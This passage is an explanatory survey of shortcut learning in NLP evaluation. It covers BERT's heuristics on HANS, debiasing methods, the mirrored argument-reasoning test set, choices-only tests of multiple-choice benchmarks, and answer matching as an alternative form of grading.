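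The 100 runs also help interpret the experiments with withheld templates, which appear to use one run each. BERT's drop from 39% to 8% on conjunctions may be partly due to chance, since ordinary runs ranged from 12% to 72%. Chance can't explain its drop from 100% to 0% on entailed passives, because no ordinary run scored below 99%.

### Training against a known cue

Writing counterexamples for every heuristic is laborious. Another remedy is to keep the data and change how much each example counts. In the product-of-experts method, researchers first train a weak model that sees only the suspected cues. They then train the main model together with it, multiplying the two models' probabilities for each label and rescaling the results so that they add up to one:

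p(label) ∝ p_main(label) × p_cue(label)

Training penalises errors in this product but adjusts only the main model. The researchers then use the main model alone.

Suppose the main model gives each of the three labels a probability of one third. On a typical pair with high word overlap, the cue model might give the right label, "entailment", a probability of 0.9, so the product is also 0.9. The push on the main model's score for the right label is one minus this probability, or 0.1, so the main model learns little from the pair. On a pair with high overlap that isn't entailed, the cue model might give the right label only 0.05. The push is then 0.95, more than nine times as strong. The rare counterexamples therefore have more influence on training, which pushes the main model less towards learning what the cue model already covers.

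The cues still have to be named, and Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automated this step in *UNMASK*. They had the language model GPT-4o propose surface patterns as short tests that a computer can run, such as whether the two sentences share more than half their words. They kept patterns that correlated with a label in two separate parts of the data, then had GPT-4o edit each pattern out of some examples to see whether the classifier's prediction changed. Three of the ten patterns they kept for MultiNLI measured word overlap.

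The table gives percentage accuracy on HANS, averaged over three runs. The first three columns of scores cover non-entailed examples only.

| Model and training | Overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | All of HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 9.5 | 1.4 | 5.3 | 52.4 |
| BERT, product of experts | 54.3 | 15.3 | 29.0 | 63.8 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 80.5 | 30.2 | 40.7 | 74.5 |
| RoBERTa, product of experts | 88.4 | 36.4 | 52.0 | 78.0 |

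The method helped both models and lowered BERT's MultiNLI score by less than one point. But BERT's three runs scored 37%, 51% and 75% on non-entailed overlap examples, so the average of 54% is only a rough estimate. A cue model that used just ten single words and could not measure overlap brought BERT to 40% in one run, so finding exactly the right cue may matter less than it seems.

RoBERTa with ordinary training also beat BERT with product of experts in every column. The two models have nearly the same architecture, but RoBERTa had much more pretraining, which apparently reduced reliance on these heuristics more than reweighting the examples did. RoBERTa still failed on most subsequence examples.

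Ravuru and Srivastava also tried LEACE, which erases the cues from a model's internal representations. It gave RoBERTa accuracies of 95%, 59% and 63% in the three non-entailed categories, the best of any method. But it largely replaced the model's bias towards "entailment" with a bias against it. Accuracy on entailed examples dropped to 59%, and the overall score fell below that of ordinary training.

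With large language models, researchers can also state the intended rule in words. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, fine-tuned the open model Llama 3.1 8B on medical cases, some of which included a suggested diagnosis. In training, the suggestion was right 70% of the time, and in the test it was always misleading. The training objective combined three losses:

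L = L₀ + λ(L₊ − γL₋)

L₀ is the ordinary loss. L₊ is the loss when the prompt starts with a sound principle, such as treating suggestions as hypotheses. L₋ is the loss when it starts with a misleading principle, and the minus sign rewards the model for doing badly there. The constants λ and γ set the weights.

Accuracy with misleading suggestions rose from 37.0% after ordinary fine-tuning to 45.2%, even though the test prompts stated no principle. Accuracy without misleading suggestions was 68.2%, so the suggestions still did substantial harm. Putting both principles into the training prompts and fine-tuning as usual gave a worse result, 20.7%. *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) proposes a method that needs no stated principle. It looks for training examples that encourage shortcuts by examining the parameter changes they would cause, then weakens their effect.

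### HANS and large language models

Large language models can attempt HANS from a prompt, without fine-tuning on MultiNLI. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested several this way in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, as part of a collection they called Shortcut Suite. The table gives percentage accuracy for three of the models, with either no worked examples in the prompt or three from MultiNLI. The entailed column gives the range over the three heuristics, and the last three columns cover non-entailed examples.

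| Model | Worked examples | MultiNLI | Entailed | Overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 85.6 | 96–97 | 100.0 | 73.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 83.9 | 91–97 | 99.3 | 71.3 | 92.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0 | 57.7 | 62–78 | 40.7 | 53.8 | 34.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3 | 57.8 | 100 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| ChatGLM3 6B | 3 | 35.6 | 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

GPT-4 largely avoided the errors that BERT made by relying on the overlap heuristic. Llama 2 did not, and when given three worked examples, it almost always answered "entailment" on HANS, although its MultiNLI score stayed the same. When the worked examples also included step-by-step reasoning, Llama 2's scores on non-entailed cases rose to 66%, 54% and 38% across the three heuristics. Yuan and colleagues conclude that such reasoning notably reduces reliance on shortcuts. Without worked examples, however, asking for reasoning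 raised Llama 2's score on overlap but lowered it on the other two heuristics, and GPT-4's score on subsequences fell from 73.5% to 61.3%.

ChatGLM3's zeros probably have a different cause. It scored 35.6% on a balanced MultiNLI sample, close to what a model would get by giving the same answer every time. It may have tended to answer "entailment" whether or not the sentences overlapped. A low score on non-entailed HANS examples is therefore evidence of a heuristic only if the model does well on ordinary examples.

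Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, tested whether fine-tuning on text written by language models would strengthen the heuristics. They had one copy of Llama 2 7B write MultiNLI-style pairs and trained another copy on them. They expected HANS scores to fall as MultiNLI scores rose, but this happened clearly in only one of six settings. Complete word overlap was more common in the generated pairs than in MultiNLI but hardly more predictive, with about 92% of such pairs labelled "entailment", compared with 90% in MultiNLI. When the researchers selected generated pairs so that overlap always meant entailment, accuracy on non-entailed overlap examples fell towards zero. This reverses the augmentation experiment and supports the same conclusion about the training data.

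Fine-tuning on NLI data can also make models rely more on cues that HANS does not cover. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports that language models rely on how often the predicates (roughly, the verbs) in the two sentences occur. After fine-tuning, the models relied more on this frequency cue and did poorly on pairs where it pointed to the wrong answer.

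Some recent work gives only an overall HANS score, which is hard to interpret. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports 52.3% for the small model Gemma 3 1B. Amplifying some of the internal components that track grammatical links between distant words raised the score to 54.9%. The model may have become slightly better at grammar, or it may only have answered "entailment" a little less often.

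There appears to be no published HANS score for the leading models of late 2026. Developers had largely stopped reporting such tests by 2024. That year, *Lost in Inference* found an NLI score in only one paper announcing a large language model, the GPT-3 paper. Given GPT-4's results, today's models would probably answer most of HANS correctly. But the templates have been public since 2019, and BERT reached 100% after training on examples made from them. A perfect score from a model with undisclosed training data would therefore be weaker evidence of grammatical understanding than one would have been in 2019.

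## Tests on answer options alone, from the 2019 argument task to current benchmarks

HANS tests only for heuristics that its builders thought of. Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao found a way to cancel whole classes of cues in a dataset of everyday arguments without identifying any of them.

### Choosing a warrant

The arguments come from readers' comments on New York Times debates. Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2018), in *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*, reduced each one to a reason and a claim. A model has to pick the warrant, the usually unstated assumption that links the two, from a pair of candidates. In one item, the reason is "People can choose not to use Google" and the claim is "Google is not a harmful monopoly". The right warrant is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, since people who avoid Google then have somewhere else to go. The wrong one is that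 all other search engines redirect to Google. ("Redirect" seems to mean something like showing Google's results, an odd usage that Heinzerling pointed out in The Gradient.)

Crowd workers first wrote the wrong warrant, which had to explain how the same reason could support the opposite claim. They then had to change it as little as possible so that it supported the original claim. This made the two warrants similar in wording, but the smallest change that reverses a sentence's meaning is often to add or remove "not".

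The dataset has 1,970 items, 444 of them in the test set. Habernal and colleagues gave ten questions each to 173 people, who averaged 79.8%. Those with extensive training in reasoning, logic or argumentation averaged 90.9%. Guessing gives 50%. Many of the 21 systems in a 2018 competition scored barely higher than that, and the winner scored 71.2%, according to *SemEval-2018 Task 12* (2018).

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, then fine-tuned the larger version of BERT 20 times, and its best run scored 77.0%. They found this suspicious. The Google item requires knowing that Google is a search engine and how consumer choice bears on monopoly, and nobody had supplied BERT with such knowledge for the task. (BERT had read Wikipedia in pretraining, so it may have had some of it.)

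### How much "not" explains

Niven and Kao looked for words that gave the answer away, and defined three measures for any such cue. Its applicability, α, is the number of items in which the cue appears in one warrant but not the other. Its productivity, π, is the share of those items in which the warrant with the cue is right. Its coverage, ξ, is α divided by the total number of items. A program that picks the warrant with the cue where it can, and guesses elsewhere, has an expected accuracy of

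ξπ + (1 − ξ)/2

The strongest single-word cue is "not". Over the whole dataset, its productivity is 0.61 and its coverage 0.64, so the program would score 0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5, or about 57%. It would score about 60% on the training set. In the test set, "not" has a coverage of 0.77 but a productivity of only 0.52, so the program would score about 52%.

"Not" alone therefore cannot explain a score of 77%. Niven and Kao found weaker cues in other common words, such as "is", "do" and "are", and in pairs such as "will not". They found that BERT relied less on "not" than simpler models did, judging by which items were easy for each model. BERT had apparently learned when to ignore the word and use subtler cues.

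### Warrants without the argument

Niven and Kao hid parts of the argument to measure all the cues together. They had tried a version of this a year earlier in *NLITrans at SemEval-2018 Task 12* (Niven and Kao, 2018), where removing the claim lowered an older kind of model's accuracy only from 64.4% to 60.6%. Each row of the table gives BERT's test set accuracy, in percent, over 20 runs.

| What BERT sees | Mean | Median | Best run |
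|---|---|---|---|
| Claim, reason and warrants | 67.1 | 71.2 | 77.0 |
| Warrants only | 65.6 | 67.5 | 71.2 |
| Reason and warrants | 60.0 | 57.4 | 75.0 |
| Claim and warrants | 53.2 | 50.3 | 73.2 |

In its best runs, BERT reaches 71% accuracy from the warrants alone. Adding the reason gains about four points and adding the claim gains two, which together account for the 77% it reaches with the full input. Niven and Kao concluded that cues account for BERT's entire performance.

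That sum is weak evidence. The gains come from separately trained models and might not add up in a third. Each gain also compares one model's best of 20 runs with another's, on a test set of 444 items where four points is about 17 items and two points about 9. Median accuracy falls by ten points when the reason is added to the warrants, and by 17 when the claim is added. Failed training runs probably explain those drops, since 5 of the 20 runs with the full argument also stayed near chance. But the sum works only for the best runs of a model that had also varied between runs on HANS, so it can't establish where all 77 points came from.

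BERT's median score was 17.5 points above chance with the warrants alone and 21.2 points above chance with the whole argument, so the warrants contain strong cues. These scores don't show whether the model that saw the whole argument relied on those cues. Srikanth and Rudinger's experiments with edited premises showed that these are separate questions in NLI.

### The mirrored test set

Workers wrote each wrong warrant to support the opposite claim, so negating the claim makes the wrong warrant the right answer. Niven and Kao used this to add a mirrored copy of every test item. In the copy of the Google item, the claim is "Google is a harmful monopoly", the reason and the two warrants are unchanged, and the right warrant is now that all other search engines redirect to Google.

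A model that ignores the claim picks the same warrant both times and gets exactly one of the two right. This holds whether it relies on "not", on sentence length or on a cue that nobody has noticed.

After training on the original data, BERT averaged 50.4% on the mirrored test set, and its best run scored 53.3%. This is much better evidence than the sum of gains because the model was given the whole argument. If a run still gets 71% of the original items right but only 50% overall, it must be getting about 29% of the mirrored copies right, which means it keeps choosing the same warrant after the claim has been reversed.

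Niven and Kao wrote that "BERT has learned nothing about argument comprehension". That fairly describes these trained models, but BERT might have learned more from other data. Fitting the original training set required little use of the claim, much as fitting MultiNLI had required little information about who did what to whom. Habernal and colleagues had already tried mirrored training data with simpler models, which did no better than chance. BERT beat chance after such training, but Niven and Kao attributed this to cues in the combination of claim and warrant.

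The Google item shows how such a cue can survive mirroring. The claim and the right warrant both contain "not" in the original, and neither does in the copy, so a model answers both versions correctly if it picks the warrant that matches the claim in having or lacking a negation. Niven and Kao avoided this problem by training only on the original data, so that such patterns differed between training and test.

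Later scores on the revised data vary widely. In *Reproduction and Revival of the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*, Rodrigues, Branco and colleagues (2020) reran six systems from the 2018 competition. The winner's score fell from 71.4% to 50.0%, and the best of the six, Niven and Kao's own entry, scored 55.5%. In *Shortcutted Commonsense*, Branco, Branco and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned newer models. RoBERTa averaged 81.5%, Google's T5 74.3% and GPT-2 54.0%.

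RoBERTa's score is weaker evidence of progress than it appears, because Branco and colleagues got scores close to it after removing part of the input. The remaining input must have included the claim, since no model can beat 50% on mirrored pairs without it. They took such results as a strong sign of shortcuts. Some of the success could still be legitimate, since a person told only that Google is not a harmful monopoly could work out which warrant fits without hearing the reason.

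Niven and Kao wanted the mirrored version to become the standard, but the original is still in use. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) includes the original among 46 argumentation tasks for eleven language models. GPT-4.1 had the best average over five reasoning tasks, but the results are not broken down by task, so they do not show how well any model chooses warrants. No leading model of 2026 seems to have a published score on the mirrored set.

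### Current benchmarks without their questions

The warrant-only run is a choices-only test, in which a model sees the answer options (here, the two warrants) but not the question (the reason and claim). Researchers can run the same test on any multiple-choice benchmark.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct answer from the options alone. If a benchmark had no training set, they trained on half of the test set and tested on the other half. The last column of the table corrects for lucky guesses. It is (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance), the share of questions the model would have to answer reliably to reach its accuracy if it picked at random on the rest. All figures are percentages.

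| Benchmark | Subject | Chance | Options only | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoldenSwag | everyday situations | 25 | 93 | 91 |
| HellaSwag | everyday situations | 25 | 87 | 83 |
| TruthfulQA v2 | common misconceptions | 50 | 83 | 66 |
| MMMU-Pro | questions about images | 10 | 51 | 46 |
| MMLU-Pro | harder version of MMLU | 10 | 41 | 34 |
| SuperGPQA | graduate-level knowledge | 10 | 34 | 27 |
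| MMLU | academic and professional exams | 25 | 39 | 19 |

GoldenSwag and TruthfulQA v2 are repaired benchmarks. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag that other researchers selected partly because models did worse on it when prompted with the options alone. But a model trained on the options alone did better on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag. TruthfulQA v2 has only one right and one wrong answer per question, a change made after other researchers showed that picking the odd one out worked well on the first version.

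Options written by language models seem to make the right answer easier to pick without the question. MMLU-Pro used GPT-4 Turbo to raise the number of options from four to ten. Accuracy from the options alone rose slightly, even though more options should make guessing harder. Qwen3-4B reached 61% from the options alone on an imitation of MMLU for which a language model wrote both the questions and the options.

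These scores reflect cues in the data, since Chandak and colleagues trained the model specifically to find differences between right and wrong options. The same model scored 41% on MMLU-Pro with this training and 23% when they only prompted it. They acknowledge that a model that also sees the question does not necessarily use the cues, as Elazar and colleagues had found in their own tests.

### Guessing the missing question

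Language models can also do well on options alone without any such training. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave twelve models only the options for 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks and told them to use any strategy necessary. All twelve scored well above chance. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions that mostly have four options.

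Letting the models reason in writing before they answered significantly improved their accuracy in 25 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark when they had the questions, but in only 15 when they had just the options. Making GPT-5 Mini reason for longer helped only slightly. So answering from the options alone does not seem to depend much on long reasoning.

To check the usual explanation, that the models exploit superficial cues, Balepur and colleagues read 180 written chains of reasoning from three models on ARC. Some did rely on such cues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled relevant facts, ruled out options that were false in themselves, or noticed what the options had in common. They also guessed the missing question and answered it. For example, if three of four options are non-renewable resources, the question is probably about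 energy sources, and choosing the exception takes some knowledge of them.

On ARC, a model's guess at the hidden question matched the real one in meaning 83% of the time when the model picked the right option and 9% of the time when it picked a wrong one. On MMLU, the figures were 77% and 13%. Superficial tricks, by contrast, were associated with wrong answers. Balepur and colleagues therefore argue that success without the question does not always indicate a flaw in the benchmark or the model, because inferring and answering a hidden question takes skill.

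This is a good objection to treating every point above chance as cheating, but it is a weaker defence of the benchmarks. The models may have seen some of the questions in training, so a correct guess could be partly memory. Balepur and colleagues could not rule this out, though no guess matched the original word for word. A model's written reasoning also may not reveal how it reached its answer. The reasoning passed several checks, for example by mentioning cues the researchers had planted, but they treat it only as soft evidence.

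The models tested on ARC and MMLU scored much higher with the question than without it, so they cannot have relied on the options alone. On SuperGPQA, GPT-5 Mini and two other models scored about the same either way when they answered without reasoning. Reasoning widened the gap noticeably, which suggests that it helped them use the question.

### Repairing the options

Some cues are easy to remove by hand. One ARC question asks what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given only the options, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model picked the glass bottle instead. The change follows an old rule for exam writers that options should be of the same kind. But this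 is a single example, and someone would have to find and fix the cue in every question.

Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, automated the cleaning of TruthfulQA v2. They described each answer by six features covering negation, hedging, length and word variety, and trained a simple classifier on them. It distinguished right answers from wrong ones with 68.9% accuracy without access to the questions. Negation was the strongest cue, as in the argument task. Leaving out the count of negations lowered accuracy to 62.5%, a larger drop than leaving out any other feature caused.

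Their method gives each pair of answers a score for how strongly it reinforces the cues:

b = Σ |β| × |Δ|

Here β is the weight the classifier gives a feature, and Δ is the standardised difference between the right and wrong answer on that feature. The sum includes only features on which the pair differs in the same direction as the dataset does on average. The program deletes the pair with the highest score, retrains the classifier and repeats until the cues are weak enough. It then restores any pairs it can without making the cues too strong again. This left 476 of 790 pairs. The probability that the classifier ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one fell from 0.715 to 0.528, where 0.5 is chance.

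This method targets cues that people can read and check, unlike AFLite's filtering of SNLI. But it removes only the cues that those six features capture, and a model like Qwen3-4B, which takes the words as input, may still use others. Some of the deleted pairs were probably sound. TruthfulQA's questions are about misconceptions, so a good answer often contains a negation, as Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge.

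The same six features exposed a cruder problem in HaluEval QA, which tests whether models can spot made-up answers. The made-up answers averaged 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3, so the classifier reached a ranking score of 0.973. Another benchmark, HaluBench, had copied 10,000 of its 14,900 examples from HaluEval QA.

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to check whether a question appears online, whether it breaks any of 19 rules for writing exams, and whether its options allow a shortcut. For the shortcut check, models answer from the options alone and then guess the question. The tool reports a shortcut only if the answer is right and the guessed question is wrong. This accounts for models' ability to infer a question from its options, which the earlier study had found, but it misses cases where a model picks the odd one out and also happens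 to guess the question.

GPT-5's judgements about shortcuts agreed with human ones 82% of the time, compared with 64% for a baseline that marked every question as sound. The audit covered twelve benchmarks and found 47% of TruthfulQA's items online. It also found that repairing a benchmark can introduce new flaws. MMLU-Pro's extra answer options lowered models' scores, but some of these options were implausible and others were correct, so some questions had more than one right answer.

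### Answers without options

Chandak and colleagues prefer to drop the options altogether. In their method, called answer matching, a model writes its own answer to the question, and a second model checks whether this answer means the same as a reference answer. The second model does not have to determine whether either answer is true.

They compared grading methods on difficult problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark for which a program can verify written answers. They measured agreement with the program using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Multiple choice scored only 0.26, mostly because models picked the right option for problems they could not solve on their own. DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, scored 0.72 when it judged answers without a reference answer and 0.98 when it had one. Even a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters reached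 0.97 with a reference answer. The choice of method also changed how some models ranked on other benchmarks.

Free answers remove every cue in the options, including the ones nobody has found. But matching works only if the question is specific enough to have one right answer, apart from differences in wording, so Chandak and colleagues had to filter the benchmarks they used. The question about exothermic reactions would not qualify because, without the options, a candle, a firework and a hand warmer would all be good answers, and none of them matches "car engine".
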